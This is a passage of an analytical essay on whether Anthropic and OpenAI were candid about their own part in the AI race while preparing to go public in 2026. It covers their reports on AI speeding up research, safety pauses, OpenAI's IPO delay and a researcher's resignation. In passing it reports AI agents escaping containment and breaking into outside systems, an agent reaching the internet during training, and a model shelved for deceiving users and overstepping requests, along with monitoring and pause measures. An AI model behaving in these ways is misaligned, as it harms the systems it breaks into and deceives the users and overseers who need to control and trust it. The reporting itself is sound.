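| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

The interval for harms includes 1, so that comparison is inconclusive. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness and low for conclusions. In the last row, sponsored studies more often drew conclusions that didn't match their own results, which is a sign of softening.

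Sponsored studies were no worse on the usual checks of method and were better at blinding, which means keeping people in a trial from knowing who receives which treatment. The bias must therefore have another source. An older review, *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality*, suggests that companies test their drugs against unsuitable alternatives and that unfavourable studies go unpublished. It found that research funded by drug companies was less likely to be published than other research. Companies may also pay mainly for trials of drugs they already expect to work, in which case the ratios overstate the bias.

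The pattern appears in newer research too. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 trials with industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding.

Researchers cannot yet do the same for analysis of the AI race. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that most trial reports declare who paid for them, and that trials in the same area are often similar enough to combine. Developers have published little analysis critical of their own part in the race besides OpenAI's 2023 forecast. Researchers would need about 210 studies from developers and another 210 from independent groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a ratio of 1.27, starting from the 50% in the example above.

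A count of these papers would also need an agreed definition of a favourable result. Agreeing on one is harder than in medicine, because a finding that a developer's launches speed up the field could raise or lower that developer's valuation.

Independent studies would also be hard to produce, because academics can't see a developer's release plans and a developer's own researchers aren't independent of their employer. Plenty of academics could otherwise write them. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) counted 4,851 papers on large general-purpose models from academic institutions and 1,425 from industry.

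This method is most promising for studying whether deadlines reduce safety testing, because the share of planned tests that a developer completed is roughly comparable across companies. If developers released those figures, outsiders could compare launches just before a funding round with launches at other times. Collecting data on enough launches for a firm answer would probably take years.

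## Reports on AI speeding up AI research, issued as two companies filed to go public

In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both took the first formal step towards an IPO and warned about recursive self-improvement, writing that AI was starting to speed up its own development. A developer that explains what is making it faster comes close to describing its own part in the race, so these reports are a good place to look for self-criticism.

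### The order of events

| Date (2026) | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May | Raises $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion | |
| 1 June | Submits a draft prospectus confidentially | |
| 2 June | | Publishes a policy blueprint |
| 4 June | Publishes *When AI builds itself* | |
| 8 June | | Announces its own confidential draft and publishes a company plan |
| 9 June | Releases Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | |

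Nolan (2026) had reported in *Anthropic leapfrogs OpenAI with a record $965 billion valuation*, the day after the funding round, that Anthropic would release a Mythos model within weeks. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards and went on general sale, while only vetted partners could use Mythos 5.

Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, wrote that both companies had released their most powerful models in the same fortnight as the warnings and the filings. The overlap in timing is clearer for Anthropic, because OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, according to Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*.

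The report appeared after investors had agreed on a price for Anthropic's May round, so it can't have raised that price. It couldn't have moved a share price either, because neither company had publicly traded shares in June. But both expected to sell many shares later, and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Joins a Massive AI IPO Pipeline Now Worth $3.6 Trillion* (2026) named them and SpaceX as the three largest AI companies preparing to list.

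### What Anthropic measured

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote *When AI builds itself* for the Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic. Most of the report's evidence is internal data that Anthropic had not published before.

| Measure | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Share of newly merged code that Claude wrote | Over 80% in May 2026, against low single digits before February 2025 | Counts lines, whatever they are worth |
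| Code merged per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level | "Almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain |
| Research staff's estimates of their own output with Mythos Preview, compared with having no AI | Median of 4 times, from 130 people | Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months | A Claude model judged success |
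| Speeding up code that trains a small AI model | 52 times in April 2026, against 3 times in May 2025 | Depends on how inefficient the starting code was |
| Picking a better next research step than a person had | 64% of 129 cases in April 2026, against 51% for the best model of November 2025 | Anthropic chose cases where the person had gone off course |

For the last measure, Anthropic went through real sessions in which a researcher was investigating a problem with Claude's help, and found moments where the researcher took an unproductive detour. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked each what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the researcher's step or the model's was better. Claude could often help a researcher who had gone off track, but it was far from replacing one who was working well. When Anthropic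 ran the test on 127 moments where the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

In one experiment, Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Each method's score was the share of the performance gap it closed between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

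None of these figures measures how much sooner the next Claude will arrive, which a study of Anthropic's effect on the race would need to estimate. Faster coding doesn't speed up the rest of a project. If coding takes half of a project's time and becomes eight times faster, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/8, or about 56%, of its original time, so it goes about 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic makes the same general point, known in computing as Amdahl's law, and reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck.

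### OpenAI's June documents and its September figures

OpenAI's June documents contained no such measurements. In its blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the company wrote that it saw "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in current systems. It wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, to develop ways to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement.

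Six days later, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's plan, *Built for broad benefit* (2026). It listed an automated AI researcher as the first of OpenAI's three main goals. They believed that by March 2028 AI systems might do "a significant fraction of our research" alongside people. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, turned this into the much stronger prediction that AI would essentially design and train its successors by that date.

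In September, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that by mid-August its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of an AI agent's running time, which may achieve more or less than a person does in a day. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, consumed more than $600 of AI output a day at customer prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000.

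OpenAI also found that researchers were running more experiments than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. It warned that agents may not explain the whole increase, because its computing power had also grown a lot over the same period. Agents still did very little high-level planning. When they successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once in more than half of cases. OpenAI concluded that agents were "meaningfully accelerating research progress" but did not quantify the overall effect.

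### What the companies said about slowing down

Anthropic wrote that having the option to slow or pause frontier development would be good for the world. It expected to slow or pause its own work if other leading developers did the same "in a verifiable manner". A coordinated pause would require an agreement between well-funded developers in several countries, a way to check that each had stopped, and rules on when the pause begins and ends. Anthropic thought this checking was possible in principle but harder than it is for missiles, because a training run is much easier to hide than a silo.

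Anthropic argued that one company could pause immediately, but that this would mostly just change who is in front. It had applied the same reasoning in February, when it dropped a promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said at the time that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone", according to *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026).

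OpenAI proposed giving governments more of the decision. It wrote in the blueprint that no single lab or company should decide the pace of AI innovation. Yet it proposed that CAISI test the most capable models before release but have no power to block them, and that developers could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. A few days later, Altman and Pachocki went a little further, calling for an international organisation that could coordinate "slowing frontier development when needed".

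These proposals, like the conditional pause that Hassabis and Amodei favoured in January, would suit both a company worried about its valuation and one that cares only about safety.

By September OpenAI had slowed some of its work unilaterally. In July, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. On 7 August it tightened restrictions on Astra, its most capable line of models, after early evidence that Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities.

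OpenAI reported that in the week after the August restrictions, the computing power used for Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by 59.2%, while the amount used for other models rose by 17.2%. Researchers had mostly moved their work to other models, and the increase there offset about 85% of the loss. These figures imply that Astra had been using roughly a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

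A developer that restricts its best model might reasonably expect credit for slowing down, so OpenAI's finding that the restriction barely reduced the amount of training is somewhat embarrassing. One week of data from one company can't establish how a longer pause would go, and work on weaker models may be less dangerous. The finding is still useful to anyone designing a pause, because it is some evidence that a pause should cover computing power as well as particular models.

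### How the companies described their own part

Anthropic was open about its models speeding up its work, and it named both itself and its product as causes. Favaro and Clark wrote that delegating work to AI "is speeding up our work" and that "AI already makes Anthropic move much faster".

In discussing the rest of the field, the report says that companies and governments will have to make difficult safety decisions "while under competitive and geopolitical pressures", but it doesn't say that Anthropic's launches put other developers under pressure. It also doesn't discuss how rivals might respond to a $65 billion funding round, or how much Claude speeds up the other AI developers who can buy it.

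OpenAI described acceleration mostly as something happening to the industry. In the blueprint, it expected recursive self-improvement to "increase competitive pressures among developers and nations". In the plan, Altman and Pachocki made an automated AI researcher a main goal of the company. Together these statements imply that OpenAI's own research will intensify the race, but OpenAI didn't draw that conclusion in either document. Altman and Pachocki came closest when they wrote that the incentives of commercial competition "are hard to escape", which presents OpenAI more as caught in the race than as helping to drive it.

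Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, welcomed the passage on competitive pressure but thought it was "not exactly leveling with you about the full scope of the problem". The passage was also less specific than OpenAI's 2023 forecast, which named a later launch of GPT-4 as a way to reduce acceleration.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published on 9 June, contains the most self-critical passage of those weeks: "We are concerned about the risks of accelerating the overall pace of AI development." The company was particularly worried about helping other developers build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards, though it was unsure how severe the risk was. It had therefore given Fable 5 a safeguard that detects requests for help with building frontier language models, such as designing AI chips or the infrastructure for large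 training runs.

Here Anthropic names one of its own products as a possible cause of acceleration and limits the product as a result. But the concern is about rivals using Claude, and the card's explanation of the safeguard doesn't cover rivals who speed up in response to an Anthropic launch. The safeguard also suits Anthropic commercially, since its terms of service already forbade customers to build competing models with Claude.

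Anthropic lost some goodwill by restricting the model. At first, Fable 5 gave worse help with such requests without telling the user. *Behold Mythos!* quotes the policy analyst Dean W. Ball, who called this "shockingly hostile". Within two days Anthropic changed the safeguard to pass the request to an older model and tell the user.

In its launch post, Anthropic explained Fable 5's new safeguards on hacking, biology and chemistry, and copying the model's abilities, but left out the one on frontier AI development. It said its goal was to bring advanced AI to as many users as possible, "as quickly and as safely as we can". Fable 5 cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview, and subscribers got it at no extra charge until 22 June.

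### Advertising or public information

Several critics thought the warnings were a way to promote the companies. The analyst Rob Enderle told SiliconANGLE (2026) that Anthropic was "hyping its capabilities to investors", although he thought the productivity gains were probably real. InvestmentNews' *OpenAI files IPO registration, but don’t expect market debut to be imminent* (2026) called Altman and Pachocki's plan "implicitly, an investor pitch" and doubted that it appeared on the day of the filing announcement by coincidence. Critics call this "doom marketing", which Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) defines as Anthropic hyping its products "as so good that they’re bad".

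Gary Marcus, an academic and prominent critic of AI hype, called the talk of slowing down "pre-IPO marketing", but he thought its purpose was to calm a public backlash. David Sacks had earlier accused Anthropic of fear-mongering to win over regulators, which the company denies. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that the call for a slowdown was genuine and said he thought Amodei "wants to keep going full speed ahead". Anthropic did not answer the magazine's questions about whether it had overstated what its systems can do.

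The companies say they want the public to be able to take part in the decision. Anthropic wrote that people outside AI companies should be involved, and OpenAI said in September that it aimed to "inform the public" and encourage other developers to publish similar figures. Neither company said in these reports that publishing would harm it in any way. Someone defending the companies could argue that they published despite such harm, but would need evidence from other sources.

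If the reports were mainly advertising, we would expect them to display impressive figures prominently, make proposals that require little sacrifice from the company, and omit any harm the company causes by competing. Anthropic's report fits this description fairly well. The eightfold increase in code is in the introduction, the admission that this figure overstates the gain comes much later, and the test that Claude mostly failed is in a footnote. The pause Anthropic proposed depends on rivals agreeing, and the company released a stronger model five days after proposing it.

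OpenAI's June documents look less like advertising, because an advertisement for AI that speeds up research would presumably include some evidence that it does. But a sales pitch can also rest on ambition, and OpenAI's plan was very ambitious.

If the reports were mainly meant to inform, we would expect them to explain their methods and limits, include some results that make the company look worse, and be updated on a schedule that doesn't depend on fundraising. We would also expect the companies to discuss their effect on rivals, since the public can hardly judge the pace of AI without knowing what drives it. Anthropic explained its methods and published several unflattering results. OpenAI did neither in June but did both in September, and its figures on computing power are the best evidence that the reports were mainly meant to inform, because they undercut its own restriction. Both companies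 said too little about their effect on rivals in their main reports, and Anthropic's system card only partly made up for it.

The timing of the warnings doesn't help much in choosing between the readings. Both companies were releasing a new model every four to six weeks, according to The Star, so a warning in almost any month would have come close to a launch. The ideas also predated the filings. OpenAI called in 2023 for an international authority that could limit how fast AI capabilities grow, and Anthropic wrote in a February 2026 risk report about accelerating other developers.

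When a company warns that its technology is hard to control, the warning may reach officials as well as investors, and officials may act on it. Most advertising doesn't carry that risk. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, citing national security concerns without defining them, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. No public evidence connects the order to Anthropic's report.

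The two readings are compatible, and most likely the companies published things that they believed and that also suited them. The public learns something important from a report on how much faster a company works, and investors can take the same report as a sign that the product is good. A stronger test would be whether the companies publish findings that could only hurt them, such as evidence that Anthropic's launches had led rivals to cut their safety testing. Neither company published anything like that in June. Concern about investors might be the reason, but so might trade secrets or the difficulty of finding out what happens inside a rival company.

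### What a company may say before an IPO

American securities law gave both companies another reason to choose their words carefully. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company may not offer shares to the general public until it has filed a registration statement, the document that contains the prospectus. Lawyers call offering them too early "gun-jumping". The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) interprets "offer" broadly, so publicity that stirs up interest in a company's shares can count even if it never mentions them. A confidential draft doesn't count as a filing for this purpose, so the restriction applied to both companies throughout June.

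The SEC allows several exceptions:

- Rule 135 lets a company announce a planned offering in a short notice with only basic facts. Anthropic used it on 1 June and gave no price or number of shares. OpenAI's *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026) cites the same rule but is chattier: OpenAI said it expected the news to leak and that some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company.
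- Rule 169 lets a company keep publishing the kind of factual information it regularly gives customers and suppliers. It doesn't cover forecasts.
- Rule 163A covers statements made more than 30 days before the public filing, as long as they don't mention the offering. The company must also take reasonable steps to stop them spreading during those last 30 days, which is awkward for an essay on its own website.
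- Rule 163B lets a company talk privately to large institutional investors to find out whether they are interested.

Anthropic's report and OpenAI's plan don't mention an IPO, a share price or investors, which is what a lawyer would advise under these rules, and neither cites a rule. Rule 163A could have covered Anthropic's report if the company made its public filing more than 30 days after publishing it. Under Rule 163B, a company could try to impress large investors in private. This matters for the advertising argument because the company would have needed publicity mainly to reach ordinary buyers.

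The law also makes the reports' caveats harder to interpret. A company can be liable for misleading investors whether or not an exception applies, and the legal protection that listed companies get for honest forecasts that turn out wrong doesn't cover IPOs. A careful lawyer would therefore have wanted Anthropic to write that recursive self-improvement is "not inevitable" and that its eightfold figure overstates the gain. Those caveats are accurate and useful, but they are weaker evidence of candour than they would have been a year earlier.

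No rule barred either company from discussing its own part in the race. The SEC worries mainly about companies promoting their shares, and a prospectus must disclose material risks anyway. Lawyers might still have preferred to save a new admission for the prospectus, where it helps protect the company if investors later claim they weren't warned. But Anthropic published its concern about accelerating other developers eight days after submitting its draft, so the pending IPO evidently didn't prevent it from discussing the subject.

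## OpenAI's decision to postpone its public share sale

OpenAI submitted its draft prospectus in June 2026, but on 11 September Sam Altman told Fortune that the company would not go public that year. He said that, given the concerns about AI safety, it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

An IPO would probably have raised tens of billions of dollars. If OpenAI postponed it for safety reasons, the company can resist strong financial pressure, and it might also be willing to publish findings that investors would dislike. But OpenAI also had financial reasons to wait, and those came first.

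### Altman's statements

Altman told Fortune that OpenAI didn't "feel pressure" to go public and that he was happy to delay if safety required it. He said the company would list when the business was ready and the time was right for society. In the reported passages, he didn't name a test result or safeguard that would determine when to list. *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) quotes him as saying he was glad to do the safety work "as a private company".

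He also defended OpenAI's complicated structure, which is split between a nonprofit and a for-profit company. He said OpenAI has to be able to make decisions that are "not obviously in the interest of our ...".

These two remarks are compatible, because Altman may have felt no pressure to go public and still have expected shareholders to object to some safety decisions. The remark about shareholders is more revealing because it shows a chief executive accepting that safety can conflict with shareholders' interests.

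Staying private doesn't remove the conflict, because OpenAI already has shareholders who would lose money if it slowed down. An IPO would add many more shareholders and a share price that could fall within minutes of bad news. It would also require OpenAI to publish a prospectus listing its material risks. Postponing the sale kept the draft prospectus confidential, so the public will wait longer to read the company's own account of those risks.

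### The financial reasons for waiting

On 25 June, the New York Times reported that OpenAI was leaning towards postponing its IPO until 2027. According to Quartz (2026), which summarised the story, advisers had given Altman a choice between waiting until 2027 to list at $1 trillion and listing sooner for less. He told them that anything under $1 trillion was a nonstarter.

SpaceX was a discouraging example. Its shares jumped after its IPO that month and then fell sharply, and Lee (2026), in *OpenAI considers pushing IPO to next year, eyeing SpaceX's post-listing slump*, connects the possible delay to that fall. The New York Times also reported that OpenAI's executives were worried about the stock market and the company's growing losses, according to Morningstar's *What Happens if OpenAI Delays Its IPO to 2027?*

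In August, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told staff that the company would be public in 2027, according to *OpenAI拟融资至多300亿美元* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Altman's announcement in September therefore added little about the date. In *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, Stan (2026) counts three successive explanations for the same date: valuation, readiness and safety. Stan adds that the earlier explanations don't make the safety explanation untrue.

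The order of events suggests that money was behind the original decision. OpenAI's safety pauses began in July, so they can't explain why it was leaning towards delay in June, though they could be a reason it has stuck to that decision. By early November, private investors were buying OpenAI shares at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, a quarter more than Altman had wanted in June, so price alone is a less convincing reason for waiting than it was. It may still be part of the reason, because selling $11 billion of shares to a few large investors is much easier than selling several times as much to the public when investors are nervous.

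The delay is a weak signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety by the standard of *Decoding Intentions*, since OpenAI would probably have waited anyway. The listing planned for 2027 should be a better test. If OpenAI turned down a good price because its safety work was unfinished, Altman's explanation would be much easier to believe. If it listed as soon as the market improved, with the same safety problems unsolved, the financial explanation would look right.

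### What OpenAI did before and after the interview

In the months around the interview, OpenAI made several decisions about safety, some of them expensive.

| 2026 | Decision | Cost to OpenAI | Effect on oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of July | Splits up the Preparedness team's work | Little or none | Probably weaker |
| Disclosed 18 August | Pauses some training for two weeks and holds back its largest planned run | High, by its own account | Stronger |
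| 20 September to 1 October | Pauses work on its most capable models | Delayed research | Stronger |
| 28 September | Confirms it has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Lost or delayed sales | Stronger, but OpenAI was its own judge |
| 18 November | Publishes its safeguards from training to release | Little to publish, more to carry out | Stronger if OpenAI follows them |

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are now each responsible for a subject such as biology or hacking. OpenAI says they all report to Saachi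 Jain, its head of safety. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness for about five months, moved to studying the implications of recursive self-improvement.

The change could help, because the people assessing a danger now work alongside the engineers building the model. But no single team sees all the risks, and some of the people who judge a model now work in the teams that want to release it. This probably weakens oversight, though perhaps not by much, since the team never made the final decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process.

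OpenAI called the change streamlining, and The Next Web linked it to the company's wish to look lean before an IPO. If The Next Web is right, investors' expectations affected OpenAI's safety staff even though the IPO didn't happen. However, nobody appears to have lost a job, so the company can't have saved much money.

In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks. The pause followed internal security tests in which its AI agents escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also said that its largest planned training run was still on hold and that tighter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

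OpenAI gave no dollar figure, but it estimated that its new monitoring system, in which automated investigators check what a model is doing, uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If the total supply is fixed, about 83 of every 100 units of computing power now go to the work and 17 to monitoring. OpenAI was short of computing power at the time. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by 11 September the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan. OpenAI could therefore have sold at least some of the computing power it used for monitoring.

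The popularity of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had just launched, caused the shortage. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, had classed Astra as the company's first model with "Critical" hacking abilities and described stronger safeguards for its release. Within about ten days, OpenAI launched the most dangerous model it had assessed, by its own scale, and Altman cited safety as a reason not to sell shares. He could reasonably reply that the safeguards made the launch acceptable, but the concerns that ruled out an IPO evidently did not stop OpenAI from launching a product that brought in revenue.

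On 20 September an agent in a training run reached the internet when it shouldn't have been able to. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, as Radar Digital reports in *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

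If the pause delayed all the money investors expect from OpenAI by 11 days, it would take about $4.3 billion off a company worth $1.25 trillion, at the 12% discount rate used earlier for a one-year delay. The real loss was probably far smaller, because OpenAI kept selling its existing products.

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, it was too deceptive and too willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them.

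This decision had the most direct commercial cost. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI had meant to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. According to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026), the model was supposed to be a major improvement at working without human help, which is the kind of work businesses pay for. But OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, and it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision may have cost it little more than a month or so of extra sales. A model that deceives its users would also have lost some customers, so OpenAI would probably have borne part of that cost anyway.

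In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gave OpenAI a fair bit of credit but argued that a private company shouldn't decide whether to release a potentially dangerous product. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result. Another company, or OpenAI in a worse financial position, might have judged the same result differently.

In an August article about the Preparedness team, The Next Web proposed judging the new arrangement by whether OpenAI announced its next pause or somebody else discovered it. OpenAI passed that test in September, when it published its own report on the incident and the pause. The shelved model is a less clear case. The Wall Street Journal broke the story, but Jain spoke to the newspaper on the record and OpenAI confirmed it the same day.

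Also on 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. It called full safety cases, the structured arguments about risk used in industries such as aviation, an "aspirational north star".

OpenAI made its more concrete commitments on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers research, internal use and public release. Models now train without an internet connection, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that one has reached the internet. For research jobs, OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). OpenAI also said that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. These measures restrict how fast it can work, though outsiders can't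 easily check that it follows them.

In these months OpenAI twice stopped important work after security failures, without waiting for its rivals. Investors may also have preferred the pauses, because carrying on could have led to another break-in, lawsuits and action by regulators. The pauses are therefore only limited evidence that OpenAI would put other concerns ahead of its investors. It has not yet shown that it would pause for long when nothing has visibly gone wrong.

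### Nothing about rivals' pace

OpenAI published a lot that autumn about the safety of its own models. It published much less about how its decisions affect other developers.

The August post is about OpenAI's own training and security. *Managing frontier AI risk* has sections on containing models during research, monitoring them inside the company, protecting the public after release, and responding to incidents. *Path to Astra* has sections on the model's hacking abilities, its safeguards, and what they mean for users. Neither has a section on competitors. In 2023 OpenAI asked forecasters how launching GPT-4 would affect the race. The launch of a model with critical hacking abilities was at least as good an occasion to ask again.

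OpenAI came closest to the subject in its policy papers. On 9 September Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, wrote that technical work inside individual companies would not be enough, and that the industry needed shared standards for when development should slow or stop. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) also endorsed four California bills, including some that OpenAI had previously declined to support. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for government action to "shift incentives" so that safety can keep up with capabilities, and promised detailed proposals on pacing later. That wording implies present incentives favour speed, but OpenAI didn't describe how they had affected its own launches.

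Altman took the same approach in private. He told staff that week that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, according to Siddiqui. Investor pressure could explain all of this, but so could a sincere belief that pausing alone does little good.

The pauses gave OpenAI an unusual chance to check whether competitors moved their launches forward when it stopped, or whether customers waiting for GPT-6.1 Astra bought Claude or Gemini instead. It had already done something similar in August, when it measured how much of their work its researchers moved to other models after it restricted Astra. An 11-day pause is probably too short to have a visible effect on a rival's schedule, but the loss of a major release might have one.

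There is no sign that OpenAI looked into this and kept the results to itself, though it may have, since data on lost customers are commercially sensitive. Its staff wrote several of these documents soon after security failures, when the urgent question was how to contain the models, so the omission is poor evidence that anyone suppressed a study.

### How private money made the delay affordable

OpenAI could postpone its IPO more easily than most companies with such large losses because private investors had committed $122 billion in March. An IPO would have triggered a $35 billion payment from Amazon, but Amazon had already paid it by the time Altman spoke to Fortune. OpenAI was about to receive any other large promised sum that a listing would have released.

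Investors also approached OpenAI in September with proposals to invest more money, according to 凤凰网, which cites CNBC. *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) reports that sources described the resulting round as an "opportunistic" bridge to an IPO. OpenAI had raised $11 billion of the round by 6 November, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026).

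OpenAI's forecast for 2026 to 2030 implied that it would burn about $56 billion a year on average. At that rate, the $122 billion would last a little over two years and the $11 billion about ten weeks. These are rough estimates because the actual rate will vary from year to year. They suggest that OpenAI could comfortably wait until 2027 but would have trouble waiting until 2029 without another very large round. Altman's claim that he felt no pressure is believable for the autumn of 2026, but it may not stay true for long.

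Investors don't seem to have regarded OpenAI's safety decisions as a disaster. The new round's price was about 47% above the March valuation of $852 billion, even though OpenAI had by then paused training twice and shelved a model.

Investors paid less than OpenAI had hoped. In September it wanted up to $30 billion at a valuation of up to $1.5 trillion, but by November it was seeking at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to 钛媒体's *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方*. The reduction came after the September pause and the shelved model, so OpenAI's safety decisions may have lowered what investors would pay. But Anthropic was meeting potential investors for its own IPO in the same weeks, and competition for their money could explain the lower price equally well.

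钛媒体 (TMTPost) reported that a group of investors from the United Arab Emirates, including the Stargate partner MGX, would be the largest contributor to the round. OpenAI was negotiating at the same time for more computing power from the Emirates, so some of these investors may also become its suppliers, like Amazon and Nvidia. That would give them more ways to object to a safety decision than a public shareholder has.

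## Anthropic's call for slower progress while preparing to sell shares

On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the company and OpenAI, a former employer, of acting irresponsibly. Anthropic was weeks away from publishing its prospectus. That weekend its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that AI developers must slow down. He published a sequel on 30 November, less than two weeks after the company's shares began trading.

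Anthropic had much to lose by alarming investors in these months, but its staff and chief executive publicly discussed the dangers of racing. They said less about how much Anthropic's own launches add to those dangers.

### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

Coxon had worked for three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. In his first post on X, which Harici reproduced, he wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

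He criticised OpenAI and Anthropic for different things. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, he thought OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Anthropic's staff understood the danger, he wrote, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. On this account, Anthropic's staff keep racing because they sincerely believe in their own carefulness, not because of investors.

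Coxon is a fairly credible witness. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. He still owned equity in OpenAI and could in theory have profited by damaging its rival, but he criticised OpenAI at least as harshly. His charge against Anthropic was also limited. He told Axios that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors, but feared that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners".

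Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right about what the staff believe: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance above 10% within a decade, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for solving alignment for superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. But he also wrote that the risk from current models is low, citing Anthropic's own risk report. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) points out that most headlines left this out. In the reported passages, Hubinger did not confirm the accusation of irresponsibility.

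He had held this view for some time. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he called most current models "pretty well aligned" but said he was very worried about future ones. He adapted the essay from a document written for colleagues about a month earlier, so at least one pessimistic internal analysis at Anthropic reached the public quickly, though it was about models rather than the company's effect on the race.

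Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, came closer to discussing money. Speaking for himself, he wrote that companies keep building despite the danger because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. "Commercial pressure" could mean pressure from customers as easily as from investors.

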